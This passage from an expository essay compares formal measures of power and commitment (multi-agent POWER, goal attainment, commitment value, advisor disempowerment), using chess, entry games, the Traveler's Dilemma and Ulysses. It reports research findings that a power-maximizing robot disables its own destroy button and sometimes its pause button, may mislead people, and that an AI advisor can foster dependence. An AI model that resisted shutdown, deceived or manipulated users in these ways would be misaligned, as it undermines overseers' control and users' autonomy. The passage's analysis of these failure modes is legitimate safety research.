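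Its main theorem concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards add up to the same total however they play. Stavrianos proves that the players' POWER adds up to at least that total, and to exactly that total only in equilibrium. If two beginners play chess, for example, each has the power to win, because good play would beat the other. With a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, their POWER adds up to 2 and their rewards to 0. If one of them improves, her opponent's POWER falls and her own stays the same, since a player's POWER depends on everyone's strategy except her own.

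### A robot that labels its buttons

Turner had at first considered a definition in which everyone else does their worst, whatever the player's goal, but decided it wasn't quite right. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the 2025 forerunner of the goal-attainment measure, uses a similar assumption to give a robot a reason to make commitments. The robot tries to increase a person's power without knowing what she wants, and it calculates her power in four steps:

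1. For each situation, the robot lists the actions it could still take. A commitment removes actions from the list.
2. The robot assumes that the person judges each of her own actions by the worst reply still on the list.
3. It predicts that she will usually choose the action that looks best for her goal by this standard, though habit or error may lead her to choose another.
4. It works out how likely she is to reach each goal, given what it actually plans to do, and combines these probabilities into a score in bits.

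Removing an action from the list either improves the worst reply or leaves it unchanged. The paper explains that this extreme caution is meant to encourage the robot to commit itself, not to be realistic.

In the paper's main example, the robot can do one of two tasks, such as cleaning the kitchen or mowing the lawn. The person wants one of them done, and she has two buttons to press. With the exponent ζ at 2, her power is as follows:

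| What the robot does | Chance of a clean kitchen if she wants one | Chance of a mown lawn if she wants one | Her power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the kitchen without waiting | 100% | 0% | 0 bits |
| Secretly plans to clean for button 1 and mow for button 2 | 50% | 50% | −1 bit |
| Commits itself to that plan, and she never presses the wrong button | 100% | 100% | 1 bit |
| Commits itself to that plan, and she presses the right button 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | about 0.36 bits |

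If the plan is secret, either button might bring the wrong task, so both look equally bad to her and she may as well choose at random. If the plan is public, the robot responds to the buttons in the same way, but she knows which one to press. The robot gives her more power by committing itself than by just cleaning the kitchen if she would press the right button more than about 71% of the time. Her empowerment is 1 bit under both plans, because the button determines the task whether or not she knows how. Heitzig and Potham therefore observe that a robot designed to maximize empowerment would have no reason to make commitments.

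Proposition 1 in the 2025 paper generalizes the example. It assumes that:

- there is only one person;
- she and the robot both choose perfectly, apart from her habits;
- the robot can commit itself at the outset to any rule that fixes one action for every situation;
- commitments don't in themselves affect her goals or her habits.

It concludes that the robot should commit itself immediately. If the robot commits to the rule it would have followed anyway, its behaviour doesn't change, so any plan the person might make works as well as before. But she now knows what the robot will do and can choose the best plan, so no goal becomes harder for her to reach and some may become easier.

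The two-button example contradicts the proof's further claim that no other commitment could be better than this one. Without a commitment, the person tosses a coin, and the robot's best choice is to clean the kitchen whichever button she presses. If the robot committed to that rule, she would have 0 bits, whereas labelling the buttons would give her 1. The proof does show that making some commitment is at least as good as making none.

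Even that conclusion depends on the robot's model of the world. The robot loses nothing by committing early because its rule can cover every situation in the model. If something happens that the model left out, the robot may be in the same position as the saver who has an emergency while the club holds her savings. The person also has to understand the commitment. If she has more possible goals than buttons, the paper suggests grouping similar goals and giving each group a button with a plan that serves it well.

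The robot's commitment raises the person's power and lowers its own. Before the commitment, the robot alone chose between the kitchen and the lawn, which gave it 1 bit of empowerment over the tasks. Afterwards the person chooses, and the robot has 0 bits. Similarly, a company that lets itself be sued gives its lender more control over whether the loan is repaid. The company does this to get the loan, but a measure of the lender's power would not count that benefit.

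The worst-case assumption also gives credit only for promises, not for threats. If the rival in the entry game expected the incumbent to do the worst it still could, it would expect a price war and stay out even without the contracts. The contracts would then add nothing to the incumbent's control. Only a promise not to fight could change the rival's mind.

Heitzig and Potham's 2026 version no longer relies on the worst case. Its proposition about commitment allows the person any beliefs about the robot that give some probability to every action it hasn't ruled out and none to the actions it has. The proposition also states that committing is usually strictly better than not committing, but it repeats the claim that the two-button example contradicts. The paper still has commitments remove actions from the robot's list, but now as part of one possible model of human behaviour.

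The new assumption allows for threats. A rival that thinks there is a 30% chance of a price war will enter if the incumbent can still choose between sharing the market and fighting, but will stay out once the incumbent has visibly ruled out sharing. The incumbent's score would still be 0 bits, however.

Heitzig and Potham also show that a robot can increase a person's power by committing to wait. Suppose she gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of getting what she wants by 1%. If the robot obeys at once, her capability for each of two tasks is about 0.89. If it first asks her to confirm, the figure rises to about 0.96, and asking a second time brings no further benefit. She can no longer get a task done with a single command, but she has more control over which task gets done. Schelling's advice to require notice before a relapse works much the same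 way.

A robot that tries to maximize such a measure may also take away options that people would want to keep. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot can disable the buttons that pause or destroy it. In their simulation, it leaves the pause button working if the chance that she will press it is below about one in eleven. It disables the destroy button unless she is very unlikely to use it, because destroying the robot would end its help permanently.

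A measure that depends on beliefs can also reward false beliefs. Heitzig and Potham warn that their robot might mislead people about one another's behaviour if this helped those people reach their goals. The same problem arises in the entry game, where an incumbent can keep its market by convincing the rival that it has signed a binding commitment when it has not.

### Putting a price on commitment

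Game theorists measure the benefit of commitment more directly, by comparing what a player gets with it and without it. *On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) distinguishes the value of committing to a single action from the value of committing to a mixture of actions. In Conitzer's game with the rows Up and Down, the leader gets 1 without commitment, 2 by committing to Down, and almost 2.5 by committing to the best mixture. Committing to a single action is therefore worth 1 to her, and committing to a mixture is worth almost 1.5.

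In the entry game, the incumbent earns 10 with commitment and 5 without it, so commitment is worth 5. This measure correctly counts the contracts as a gain, but it is a poor measure of the incumbent's power. A firm that no rival could challenge is in at least as strong a position, yet commitment is worth nothing to it because it earns 10 whether or not it can commit.

Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, avoid this problem by using the payoff itself. They define a player's *commitment value* as the payoff she can guarantee by committing first, if the other player sees the commitment and responds rationally. On this measure both firms score 10. Additional actions never lower a player's commitment value, since she can commit not to use them, but they can lower what she gets in equilibrium without commitment.

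Leonardos and Melolidakis use the Traveler's Dilemma as their example. Two travellers have lost identical suitcases, and each claims a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. The airline pays both of them the lower claim, but gives the lower claimant $2 extra and the other $2 less. If the first traveller can only claim $100, the second does best to claim $99, and the first gets $97. If both can claim any amount, each has a reason to undercut the other, and in the only equilibrium they both claim $2. Gaining 98 options has cost the first traveller $95. If she can publicly commit to claiming $100, she can still be sure of $97. Leonardos and Melolidakis calculate that committing to the best random mix of claims brings both travellers close to the most they could get together. They note that people in experiments behave much more like this than like the equilibrium.

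The benefit of commitment can be ambiguous when a game has more than one equilibrium. In Chicken, a driver who commits first gets 10. Without commitment he might get 10 or 0, depending on which of the three equilibria the drivers settle into, so commitment is worth either nothing or 10.

His commitment value is 10 in any case, but some games don't give the leader a single payoff either. Suppose a supplier can send a factory's parts by road or rail at the same cost to itself, and the factory earns 4 if they come by road and 10 if by rail. Either choice is rational for the supplier, so the factory could earn either amount. Leonardos and Melolidakis use the lower figure because it is the most the factory can guarantee. In Conitzer's game, by contrast, the leader can settle the follower's choice by playing Down slightly more than half the time.

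Commitment has no value in a zero-sum game between two rational players. Leonardos and Melolidakis show that this is also true of a somewhat wider class of games in which one player's gain tends to be the other's loss. Stavrianos's theorem is about constant-sum games, which in the two-player case are the games where leaving out commitment matters least. Leaving it out matters much more in Chicken and the entry game, where both sides want to avoid a crash or a price war.

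### Judging by one person's aims

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) measures a person's loss of power against the aims she started with. It considers how she might lose power through an AI system that can only give advice, even though such a system seems safe because she can always ignore it. For example, someone who asks for driving directions every day may stop checking them and, after a year, be unable to find the way alone.

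Oberman represents a person's reliance on an advisor by ε, the fraction of the time that she does what the advisor recommends. Advice that encourages dependence increases ε, and ε gradually falls if the advisor stops encouraging dependence. Her power is the value she can guarantee through her own choices, whatever the advisor says. Suppose that each day she chooses between a hard task she values at 1 and an easy one she values at 0, and that she would always choose the hard one if left alone. If ε is 0.2, she can guarantee only 0.8 a day on average, because the advisor might always recommend the easy task.

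Oberman divides the overall loss into parts:

loss = displacement + channel loss − benevolence

*Displacement* is the harm the advice has already done to her situation, and *channel loss* is the value she can no longer guarantee from that situation. *Benevolence* is a credit for an advisor that treats her better than it might. In the example, nothing carries over from one day to the next, so displacement is zero. An advisor that recommends the easy task causes a loss of 0.2 a day. An advisor that recommends the hard task causes a channel loss of 0.2 but receives a credit of 0.2, so the overall loss is zero. She can still guarantee only 0.8, because if the advice changed, she could not fully resist it.

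The Sirens can be treated as advisors of this kind, since they can harm Ulysses only by singing to him. Suppose getting home is worth 1 to him and dying is worth 0. If there is a 50% chance that he will obey the song, he can guarantee only 0.5 when he is free to steer. If he is tied up and can count on his crew, who cannot hear the song, he can guarantee 1. He would also score 1 if he had ordered them to take him straight to Ithaca, an order that left him with 0 bits under the measure that counted end states.

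Oberman's guarantee does much worse with threats because it assumes that the other party may do anything. An uncommitted incumbent can be sure of at least 5, since it can share the market if the rival enters. Once it has signed the contracts, the worst case is that the rival enters anyway and starts a price war, leaving the incumbent with 0. Commitment value instead rises from 5 to 10, because it assumes that the rival will respond rationally. If the rival would enter regardless, Oberman's figure is the right one.

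Oberman also offers a way to compare situations without choosing an aim. One situation gives an agent at least as much power as another if it serves every possible aim at least as well, which means that every future available in the second is also available in the first. All scores that follow this rule rank such pairs the same way, but they can rank other pairs differently.

Many cases of self-binding fall into the second group. The bound incumbent shares no end state with the unbound one, and Ulysses tied up shares none with Ulysses free to steer for the Sirens. A score can rank such pairs only by weighting the aims, equally or unequally, and the choice of weights decides whether self-binding looks like a gain or a loss.

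### Comparing the alternatives

The table compares what each approach requires and how it treats a binding that turns out badly and cannot be undone.

| | Goals | Other people | Several equilibria | Harmful permanent binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Multi-agent POWER** (Stavrianos) | How likely each possible goal is | Their strategies, which it takes as fixed | A separate score for each | A loss if it rules out goals she might have |
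| **Goal attainment** (Heitzig and Potham) | A list of possible goals, counted equally | How they behave and, for commitments, what they believe | The model of behaviour has to settle which one occurs | A loss at every later date |
| **Benefit of commitment** (Letchford and colleagues) | Both sides' actual payoffs | A rational response to what they see | Depends on the equilibrium without commitment | A loss only if the payoffs include the harm |
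| **Guaranteed value** (Oberman) | The person's original aims | How far she follows advice; otherwise it assumes the worst | A single worst-case value | A loss by her original aims |

Predicting other people is especially hard when a commitment depends on what they notice. Measures of the benefit of commitment usually assume that the follower sees what the leader has done, but *The Fragility of Commitment* showed that the benefit can disappear if looking reduces the follower's payoff even slightly.

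Predicting even one person's behaviour can be difficult. In an example from *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, someone can stay and keep collecting a reward, or leave for good and get nothing. She makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Expecting to choose well in future makes staying worth more to her, so she chooses more carefully now, and expecting to blunder has the opposite effect. At one level of rationality, the chance that she stays could be 52%, 59% or 72%, because each figure is the chance that results if she expects it. The 2026 version avoids this ambiguity by taking her behaviour as given and assuming that no situation recurs.

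Permanent harm is easier to detect if the measure keeps a person's original situation as its baseline. Oberman imagines someone who can stay in a good state or move to a bad one that she can never leave. If an advisor recommends the bad state every day and she follows the advice only 5% of the time, she has about an 8% chance of still being in the good state after 50 days. Once she has moved, limiting the advisor's influence would not bring her back, and the index would still count the loss.

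The baker's contracts are harder to judge because they become harmful only when her aims change. Goal attainment counts them as a loss from the start, while a measure based only on her original aim would still count them as a success long after her back gave out. Oberman leaves changing aims to future work.

As a compromise, Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each possible goal by how likely the person is to have it and updating the weights as evidence comes in. Suppose the baker wants either to have the town to herself or to share it, and w is the probability that she wants it to herself. With the contracts, she would get what she wanted with probability w, and without them, with probability 1 − w. If w is 90% when she signs, the contracts raise her chance from 10% to 90%. If w has fallen to 20% after her back gives out, they lower her chance from 80% to 20%. The measure then counts the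 contracts as a gain while they serve her purpose and as a loss when they stop doing so.

To use such a measure, somebody has to estimate what the baker wants. Heitzig and Potham had tried to avoid this because people's goals change and are hard to identify from their behaviour. They would adjust how quickly the estimate is updated, but no single speed suits every case. With fast updates, the measure will soon reflect the baker's bad back, but the slave's score will also rise as he stops wanting what his master forbids. With slow updates, the measure will continue to count what the slave has lost, but it will also count the baker's contracts as a success for years after she has started looking for a partner.
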